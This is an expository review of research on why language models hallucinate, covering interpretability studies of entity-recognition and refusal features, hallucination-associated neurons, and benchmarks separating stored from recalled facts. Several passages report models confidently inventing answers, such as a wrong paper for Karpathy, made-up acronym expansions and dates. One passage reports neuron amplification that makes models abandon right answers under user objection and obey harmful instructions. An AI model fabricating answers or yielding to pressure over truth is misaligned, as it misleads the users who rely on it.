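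When given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, Haiku continued it with "Pickleball". Such a sentence usually ends with the name of a sport, so this is a sensible guess for a system that predicts text. When the researchers asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

The graph for the chat version contains two competing pathways. In one, features related to sport promote the names of sports. In the other, "can't answer" features promote an apology. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so Haiku appears to decline by default in every chat. The name "Michael Batkin" also activates "unknown name" features, which further strengthen the "can't answer" features, and Haiku apologizes.

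When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". On this account, the model declines unless something signals that it knows the answer, so it does not need to detect ignorance.

The interventions mostly support this picture. When Lindsey and colleagues promoted the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, and in some cases chess. When they inhibited the same features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". In one exception, activating the "unknown name" features was apparently not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

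### A familiar name and an unfamiliar paper

The researchers then looked at a hallucination that occurs without intervention. They asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher in their own group, Haiku declined to name a paper without verifying it.

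The "known answer" features were inactive in the Batson prompt, but several were active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than for Jordan. These inhibited the features that would have led Haiku to decline. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name and treated this as a sign that it could answer. Haiku eventually declined when they substantially inhibited the "known answer" features.

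The recognition account adds a reason why a model that invents a reference doesn't detect that it lacks the right title. Authors whose names appeared often in its training data are the most likely to pass the recognition check.

The intervention on the Karpathy prompt is weaker evidence than it may seem. Inhibiting the same features also made Haiku hesitate about Michael Jordan's sport, which it knows. The result shows that these features influence whether Haiku answers, but not that they misrepresented what it knew about Karpathy. Their weak activity could be an accurate signal of partial knowledge, in which case the mistake is that Haiku answers when the signal is so weak.

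Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from the successes. They also note that the stand-in model reproduces Haiku imperfectly and copies its attention patterns without explaining them. To get interesting effects, they had to use interventions that were strong compared with the features' activity on the original prompts, which they think suggests they have found only part of the mechanism. The study is good evidence that such a circuit exists, but a few selected prompts can't show how many hallucinations it causes.

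### Known and unknown entities in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in models that anyone can download. They studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the main findings on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Their questions covered basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

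To find the relevant features, they compared how often each one was active on known and on unknown entities. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the smaller Gemma model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model declined some of them. Promoting the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to nearly 100%, while promoting the known-entity feature lowered them slightly. In one example, the model declined a question about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when the known-entity feature was active. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights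 so that no layer could write in the direction of the unknown-entity feature. The effects were smaller in the two larger models.

They found these features in the pretrained model, before fine-tuning taught it to refuse anything. Because the same features affect refusals in the chat model, they suggest that fine-tuning made use of a signal that pretraining had already produced.

The features also affected recall. In Gemma, some parts of the later attention layers carry facts from an entity's name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These parts attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Promoting the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to a known name, so a wrong result from the check might also keep a model from using a fact it has. The graphs of Haiku could not have shown this effect because attention patterns were held fixed when they were computed.

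A model's response does not always reflect a clear internal signal of what it knows. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for entities it did not know.

### Steering beyond the natural range

Ferrando and colleagues steered by adding a vector about twice as long as the one it modified. Adding a vector that large can change an output through pathways the model does not normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested the same features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model at values that occur on ordinary questions.

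They first confirmed the original effect. Strong steering raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown-entity feature at the last token of the name to a value near the top of its natural range. Abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The same edit raised abstention by 12 points when they used the far higher value that steering reaches.

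In another test, they copied feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown question to its known match reproduced about 12% of this gap, and copying it the other way removed about 7%. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of these effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

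They also compared questions that used a common name with questions that used a rare name for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's whole internal state at the common name into the question with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-entity feature lowered it by 0.2 points. The state at the name therefore carries information that matters for the answer, but this feature accounts for very little of it.

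Che and Li had more success with a broader signal, the average difference between a model's internal states for known and unknown entities, which they used as a single direction. In Llama 3.1, giving known entities the values of unknown ones along this direction reproduced 89% of the gap in abstention between the two groups, but the reverse exchange removed only 7%. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%. Other parts of Llama may carry the same information and compensate when one copy is removed. The results are consistent with both models having some check on knowledge, but they count against the idea that a single feature performs it.

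### Detecting ignorance without acting on it

A model can distinguish real from invented entities almost perfectly and still not use that distinction to decline questions about the invented ones. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) showed this for Gemma 2 in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on questions about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. From the fifth layer on, the probe separated the two without error. But when the researchers shifted the model's internal state along the average difference between the two groups, the model declined less often and fabricated more.

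Names like Norlandia sound invented, so the probe may have had an easy task. Galeone and colleagues reply that one part of the model's attention also separated common real entities from obscure ones almost perfectly. They also found that the direction for detecting fake entities was nearly perpendicular to a direction that produces refusals, and that fine-tuning did not change the angle. They conclude that this geometry forms during pretraining. But they took both directions from the output weights for words they had picked, such as "Unfortunately" and "cannot", so the unchanged angle mainly shows that fine-tuning barely changed those weights.

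Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* looked for entity features in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger and more recent reasoning model. The best feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary probe scored 0.887, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to Che and Li's summary, steering a single feature did not improve the model's calibration, and removing several features increased hallucination. Ferrando and colleagues' detection result has therefore held up on a model three times the size of their largest, but controlling whether the model answers has not become any easier.

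*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows how a signal inside a model can control the wording of a refusal without containing a judgement about knowledge. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. Pushing the model's internal state in one direction made most of its false answers begin like refusals, typically with "As", but only about a third became actual refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same word, without changing its internal state, worked equally well. Pushing the internal state in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers and left the right answers intact.

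This model did not seem to decline by default either. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. Another 153 questions concerned obscure facts that were probably in its training data. It got about two thirds of these wrong and never declined. Kazei also found no distinct feature for false answers, and suggests that they come from the model's ordinary attempt to answer when the fact is missing. Haiku's default of declining is therefore probably not a general property of language models.

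### Familiarity with a name

The Karpathy example suggests that the internal check may measure how familiar a name is rather than whether the model has stored the answer. If a name appeared often in training, the model has probably stored some facts about that person, but not necessarily the one needed to answer the question.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tests this on Bielik, a family of Polish language models. It reports that the spread of activity within the network shows whether a name is familiar, but is a poor guide to whether the model will answer correctly about the athletes it does know. For example, the spread can show that the name "Roman Lewandowicz" is new to a model, but not that the model is about to credit the real footballer Robert Lewandowski with an invented world championship.

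Some internal signals predict errors. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features in an earlier Gemma chat model whose activity just before an answer differed between questions it got right and questions it got wrong. The best feature distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. A model that used this feature to decide when to abstain would avoid some false answers but also withhold many right ones.

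### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of hallucination in single neurons of the feed-forward layers. They asked each model the same trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining. For each neuron, they measured its contribution while the model produced the words of the answer:

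contribution = size of the neuron's output / size of the whole layer's output

They then trained a classifier to predict from these contributions whether an answer was false, with a penalty that forced it to rely on few neurons. It selected between 1 and 35 neurons in every 100,000. The table shows how accurately the classifier detected hallucinations. The figures in brackets are the results for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

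| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
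| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The selected neurons beat the random ones in every test except the one on invented entities in Llama 3.1 8B. Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon a right answer when a user objected and obey harmful instructions. Compliance rose with an average slope of about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the larger ones. If the slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, going from 0 to 3 raised compliance by about 9 and 7 points respectively. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying a request ahead of truth, and that guessing is one form of it.

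This would suit the objective account, since rewarding models for answering would produce a habit of complying. But the neurons also predicted hallucination in the pretrained versions of the models, and fine-tuning changed them less than most other neurons. Gao and colleagues connect this finding to the theory that next-word prediction produces false statements. The finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that graders taught the models to guess. The neurons may also reflect uncertainty about the words of an answer, since the researchers chose them for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, not answers from abstentions.

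Later tests weakened the claim that these neurons control hallucination. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They could again detect hallucinations, but switching the neurons off had little effect. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia in Gemma, and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions in MedGemma. Accuracy might be expected to rise if the neurons caused false answers, but the scoring counted refusals as errors, so the fall could partly reflect more caution. Switching off random neurons instead gave 48.2% on trivia, only one point higher than switching off the identified ones.

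Cavus and colleagues also found that 19 of the 22 neurons they examined in Gemma behaved much like neurons the classifier had not selected. Retraining the classifier on resampled data often produced a different set. The signal seems to be spread over many neurons, and the penalty picks a few of them somewhat arbitrarily.

The signal also carries over poorly between domains. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models on six domains, including law, finance and moral reasoning. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in the others, which is little better than chance. If hallucination came from one general check on knowledge or one general tendency to comply, the signal should have transferred better.

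### A malfunction or a trained habit

The default to decline favours the training-objective account. Haiku guessed a sport for Michael Batkin when continuing text but declined when acting as an assistant, and the "can't answer" features depend on the chat format. Fine-tuning appears to have connected a signal from pretraining to a habit of declining. How well that connection works would then depend on what developers reward. Kazei's comparison of models also supports this account. Internal signals predicted right answers much better in Llama 3.2 3B than in Qwen3-1.7B or Gemma 2 2B, and Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3 included a stage that taught the model to decline questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on the other two. This evidence is only suggestive, because the three models differ in many other ways.

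The Karpathy error can also reasonably be called a malfunction. The circuit's apparent job is to stop Haiku from answering when it lacks the fact, and here it failed. A user would have no way to see the failure, and neither a better scoring rule nor a stronger tendency toward honesty would help if the model wrongly registered the answer as known. A defender of the objective account can reply that training may never have required more than a check for familiar names. If the examples of declining mostly concerned people unfamiliar to the model, that check would have given the right result on nearly all of them, and the circuit does what training selected it to do.

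The disagreement is partly about what "malfunction" means, but experiments can test some of it. Suppose a model's check gives each question a score, and the model answers when the score is above a threshold. The model may answer too often because the threshold is too low, or because the score doesn't separate questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. In the second case, changing the threshold won't solve the problem. If 100 questions about famous researchers all score 0.8, and the model has the right paper for 40 of them, it must either give 60 wrong answers or withhold 40 right ones.

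A useful experiment would therefore measure the "known answer" features on questions about many researchers whose names are equally familiar. If the features are reliably weaker when the model cannot name a paper, the score is sound and training has set the threshold too low. If they are equally active whether or not it can name one, the recognition account is right about these cases. Haiku's weaker activity for Karpathy than for Jordan hints at the first result, but that comparison involves two people and two different kinds of question.

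A second experiment would start from one pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning. Some copies would learn to decline questions about unknown people, and others would also learn to decline questions about famous people when the particular fact is missing. If the second group made fewer errors on new questions about famous people without losing right answers, then the network already had information about which facts were missing, and training had failed to connect it to the decision to answer. Yang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, developed a method that could help with this test. It trains the effect of steering into the model's weights, so it targets the decision to answer rather than the facts. In either experiment, the strength of any intervention should stay within the range that Che and Li observed on ordinary questions, since a very strong intervention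 can make a model decline almost anything.

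## Whether the facts behind wrong answers are missing, damaged or out of reach

When a model gives a wrong answer, it may never have stored the right one, later training may have damaged what it stored, or the fact may be intact but out of reach for the question as asked. An ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish these cases. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tries to separate facts a model never stored (the empty shelves) from facts it stored but cannot produce (the lost keys).

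### Encoding a fact and knowing it

The benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact links two things that the article mentions, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk, the Manchester club where it played its first gig. A direct question follows the order of the article and asks where Oasis played its first gig. A reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

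The researchers test whether a model has encoded the fact by showing it the article up to the point where the club's name would appear. In one task the model completes the sentence, and in the other it answers a direct question that replaces the unfinished sentence. They then test whether the model knows the fact by removing the passage and asking four questions, two direct and two reverse. One question in each pair stays close to the article's wording and the other uses everyday language. Four multiple-choice versions bring the total to ten questions per fact.

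The model answers each question eight times, and a second model marks the answers. The grade for a question is:

g = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

A model counts as encoding a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as knowing it if g is above 0.5 on all four questions. The researchers ask the four questions with and without thinking, the step-by-step text many models generate before answering. They measure encoding only without thinking, because thinking might let a model work out a fact it had not stored.

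These tests give five profiles.

| Profile | Passes an encoding task | Knows the fact without thinking | Knows it with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

A model that has encoded the fact might finish the Wikipedia passage with "the Boardwalk" but name another venue when asked where Oasis played its first show. If it still names the wrong venue even with thinking, that is a recall failure. In recall with thinking, it might first write down what it has encoded about the band's early days in Manchester and then name the Boardwalk. A model that never encoded the fact could still guess correctly by inference, reasoning that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted early gigs by new bands.

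### What thirteen models had stored

Calderon and colleagues collected about 4.5 million responses from 13 models. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of those models. The last four are versions of Google's open Gemma 3 model, ranging from 27 billion to 1 billion parameters.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
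|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts, and with thinking they still failed to recall 11 to 12%. Recall failures outnumbered encoding failures by about three to one in GPT-5 and nearly seven to one in Gemini 3 Pro. On these facts, at least, missing knowledge is rarely the reason the strongest models answer incorrectly.

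Small models fail to encode many facts. As Gemma 3 grows from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rise and then level off at about a third. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more facts but does not necessarily get better at recalling them. Their figures suggest, however, that recall also improved with size. Of the facts it had encoded, the smallest Gemma model recalled about 6% without thinking, and the next three recalled 24%, 37% and 47%, so even the largest directly recalled less than half.

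### Rare facts and reversed questions

Earlier researchers mostly attributed errors about rare facts to limited capacity. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. Thinking reduced the recall gap to 12.5 points.

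Reverse questions are also harder. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues documented what they called the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. Thinking narrowed the difference from 9 points to 2.

In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones for any model, and they were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the link in both directions but fail to produce the answer in one. That inference is doubtful because a list of options lets a model work forwards. Given four bands and the Boardwalk, it can go from each band to the place it first played, which is the direction it learned. The result does show that the parameters contain the information needed to choose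 correctly.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

The definitions make encoding much easier to demonstrate than knowledge. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent. It would count as encoding 96% of the facts, because passing either of two tasks is enough, but as knowing only 41%, because it has to pass all four questions. The gap is large even though all the tests are equally hard.

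The same arithmetic can produce a pattern like the popularity result. If the chance of passing each question is 90% for popular facts and 80% for rare ones, the gap is 3 points for encoding and 25 points for knowledge. This example exaggerates the effect because it treats the results as independent, when a model that can answer one question about Oasis can probably answer the others. The direct questions alone give a fairer estimate. GPT-5 knew about 65% of its encoded facts by the full standard and 83% by the direct questions, so about a sixth were out of reach even when the question asked for the fact in the same direction as the article states it.

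The encoding tasks also give the model a lot of help by supplying a passage, typically about 100 words long, that leads up to the answer. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its four founders and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. The researchers tried to exclude completions that a model could guess, so the passage probably doesn't give the answer away, but it may strengthen an association that would otherwise be too weak to use. People who ask a chatbot questions rarely supply such a passage.

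Wikipedia is also a favourable source, because developers are likely to give it priority in pretraining. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could test small models as well. The figure of 95 to 98% is therefore a poor guide to facts such as a private person's birthday or the title of a dissertation, which may appear once in the training text or never.

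The study's results bear on why an answer is wrong, but they cannot explain why the model answered instead of abstaining. The instructions were to respond only with the answer. If a model responded "I don't know" anyway, the marker put the response in a category that does not count towards the grade, so a model that abstained seven times and was right once would get the same perfect grade as one that was right eight times. Abstentions and partly right responses together made up less than 5% of the total, so they barely affect the profiles.

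### Right answers that a model never writes

If a model has stored a fact that it cannot produce, its internal activity should contain some trace of the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such traces in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. For each question they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it had not come up. They then measured how well different scoring methods separated right answers from wrong ones:

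K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and in 1,000 attempts it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Two right and four wrong candidates make eight right-wrong pairs to rank. The probabilities of the answers ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. When the researchers showed Gemma each candidate and used the probability it gave to calling the answer true, K rose to 0.625. A probe that read Gemma's internal state ranked all eight pairs correctly.

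Across the three models, the probe's average K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based method's. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also required that the model had not produced any other correct answer.

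The researchers kept the facts in the test questions out of the probe's training data, which guards against the probe learning those facts itself and making the model appear to know them. Luck is a bigger concern for the 9%, because with only four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put the reference answer first one time in five. Luck cannot explain the average gap, which was statistically significant for every model and type of question.

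This hidden knowledge currently has limited practical value. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest out of the 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The same probe would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates. So for many of these questions, a better method of choosing among the model's answers would not help, because none of them is correct.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

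Thinking can help a model recall a fact, such as where a band first played, though the reason is less obvious than in mathematics, where an answer depends on intermediate steps. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had found to be encoded but not directly known, compared with at most about 20% of the facts that were not encoded.

They considered three explanations. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that a model with no right answers in eight attempts now gets two. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it recall the stored one. Variety cannot be the main reason in models trained to think, because their right answers became more consistent. Inference should depend less than recall on whether the particular fact was encoded. The researchers therefore favour better recall, though encoded facts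 may also have already been closer to passing the four questions.

Gemma 3 has no special training for thinking. When prompted to reason step by step, its three larger versions instead became more likely to produce at least one right answer but less likely to be right consistently. Writing more text is apparently not enough unless training has taught the model to use it.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined how the extra text helps. They used models whose thinking can be switched on or off, so the parameters were the same either way. In one experiment, they replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of simple questions. A single "Let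 me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the gain came from the additional computation and not just from the change of mode. But on the SimpleQA questions the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler, and no amount of filler matched real thinking when the researchers counted success over as many as 100 attempts.

The content of the thinking accounts for the rest. Without thinking, Gemini answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched thinking off and gave Gemini the list without the statement that revealed the answer. Gemini was right again, but it named the seventh king when given filler of the same length instead. They call this factual priming, meaning that related facts make the right one easier to retrieve. A list of nine kings also removes the need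 to count, so the example isn't a pure case of priming. But lists of recalled facts worked better than filler across both sets of questions, most of which don't require steps like counting.

The model writes these related facts itself, so some of them are false. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of the final answers were right when a search tool confirmed every fact in the thinking, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both false intermediate facts and false answers, which would account for part of the difference. But even among attempts at the same question, those with false facts in the thinking did worse.

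Models also do not make full use of thinking when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions. The models recalled facts better when explicitly asked to think step by step, a request such models do not need for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers could also teach a model to recall its stored facts better.

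### Errors that a rewording can correct

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a simpler test that doesn't need the original article. They ask a question in many equivalent ways, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings without adding information. If the model gets the original question wrong but answers any other version correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion. The term comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often say "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If the model gives a confident wrong answer to every version, they call the error a confabulation. If it never answers correctly but admits uncertainty at least once, they class the response as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination.

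They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from SimpleQA and a trivia set. With ten rewordings of each question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Semantic illusions stayed at about the same level, but the labelling rule prevents them from falling, because a single right answer outweighs any number of admissions of ignorance.

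The share of semantic illusions probably overstates how often the model had the fact. Gemma answered a typical question in this group correctly on only 17% of its rewordings, and Llama on 13%, so some of the right answers may be lucky guesses. If a guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, ten independent guesses will include at least one right answer about 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues warn that the share could also be too low, since testing more rewordings might turn some confabulations into semantic illusions. The distinction still has some predictive value. Seven existing methods for reducing hallucination, which had no access to the labels, corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations.

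### What each account can claim

These results suggest that when the strongest models get prominent facts wrong, the facts are rarely missing. Missing facts could still explain errors in small models, and nobody has ruled them out for obscure facts in large ones. It is harder to judge whether facts are damaged, because all of these researchers tested finished models and could not compare recall before and after the supposed damage. The Volvo error looks like interference between two things with the same name, yet the probe could still find the right link. Kaplan and colleagues noted that interference from fine-tuning might likewise disrupt recall while leaving the fact encoded.

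Someone who blames hallucination on faulty storage could reply that a fact is badly stored if the model produces it only after seeing 100 words of its original context. That is a reasonable use of "badly stored", but it implies a different remedy. Adding parameters would help less than training that links each fact to the various ways people ask about it.

These facts were almost certainly in the training text, so the objective account's theorem about facts missing from that text does not help explain the errors. The pretraining objective could still explain the poor recall. Next-word prediction trains a model to produce "the Boardwalk" after a passage about Oasis, but nothing in that passage trains it to produce "Oasis" after a mention of the club. A model trained this way could well recall facts most easily from the context in which it learned them. This explanation is separate from the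 claim that scoring rewards guessing.

The evidence on whether models are guessing is mixed. Thinking turned many false answers into true ones with no change in the reward, so those errors were not just guesses made to score well when the model lacked a fact. But the drop in confabulations from 36% to 4% suggests that models can often admit they don't know an answer if invited to. That supports the view that they answer out of habit, at least for the two small models that Kim and colleagues tested.

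A complication for the recognition account is that an internal check could correctly register that a fact is stored, and the model could still answer wrongly because it cannot recall the fact. To prevent that error, the check would have to predict recall, but the known-entity features described earlier may track only familiarity. Gemma 3 27B would be a good model for testing this, because it encodes but cannot recall about a third of the benchmark's facts, and does not encode almost another quarter. If its internal signals of knowledge were as strong for encoded facts it cannot recall as for facts it recalls directly, the check would be detecting storage and missing recall failures.

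## What models do when a question lies beyond their knowledge

Calderon and colleagues tested facts that large models had probably stored. Other researchers ask about things a model cannot have learned, such as diseases and battles that do not exist, or things so obscure that it has probably learned very little about them. The model can then only abstain, make something up or guess correctly by chance, and what it makes up is evidence about the cause of hallucination.

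### An acronym and a birthday

When Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different made-up expansion without searching the web. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, after a caveat that the letters can mean different things. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials don't match "PGGB".

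Two of the three invented expansions fit the acronym's letters, the only clue in the question, and all three resemble real names from mathematics, commerce or finance. A model that has learned what expanded acronyms look like, but not what this one stands for, would produce something similar if it simply predicted a likely continuation. GPT-5's opening remark about context is the closest any of the models came to abstaining.

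Kalai and colleagues asked a model for one man's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. A model that picked dates at random would give three different ones about 99% of the time, while a model that had firmly stored one wrong date would keep giving that date. The answers look like guesses, but three answers about one man are too few to show how common such guessing is.

### Invented diseases, conferences and battles

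*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested the same behaviour with 62,411 names for things that do not exist. About 37,000 are technical terms from medicine, science and law. A program made these by replacing words in real terms with other words or blends of two words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The rest are names of events, works and places, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "Methods in Intelligent Human", which the program assembled from common patterns and rarer words. Jung and Gonen then searched more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text and discarded any name that appeared there.

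The questions were whether each thing exists, what its name means, when it originated and where it originated. The last three presuppose that the thing exists. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each response by whether it abstained, and the hallucination rate is the share of responses that did not abstain.

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the whole collection. Their average hallucination rate was 16.2% on questions about whether the thing exists and 33.4% on questions about what the name means. Rates over all the questions ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table gives hallucination rates, in per cent, on smaller samples that Jung and Gonen also gave to other models.

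| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Names: does it exist? | Names: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 8.0 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 4.7 | 61.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 3.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 29.3 | 28.6 |

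With low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS 20B accepted only about 4% of the invented terms as real when the question raised the possibility that they were not. Yet it explained the meaning of more than half of them. Its parameters were the same both times, so it must often have had some evidence that a term was unfamiliar and answered anyway. This is easier to explain as a tendency to accept the question's premise than as faulty stored knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar gap for terms but not for names.

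Some of the gap may come from the test. A model that always answered "no" when asked whether something exists would score perfectly on that question without recognising anything. To check for general caution, Jung and Gonen also asked some of the models about real concepts. Most of the models abstained much more on the invented concepts, but the three that abstained on those most often (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common, real ones.

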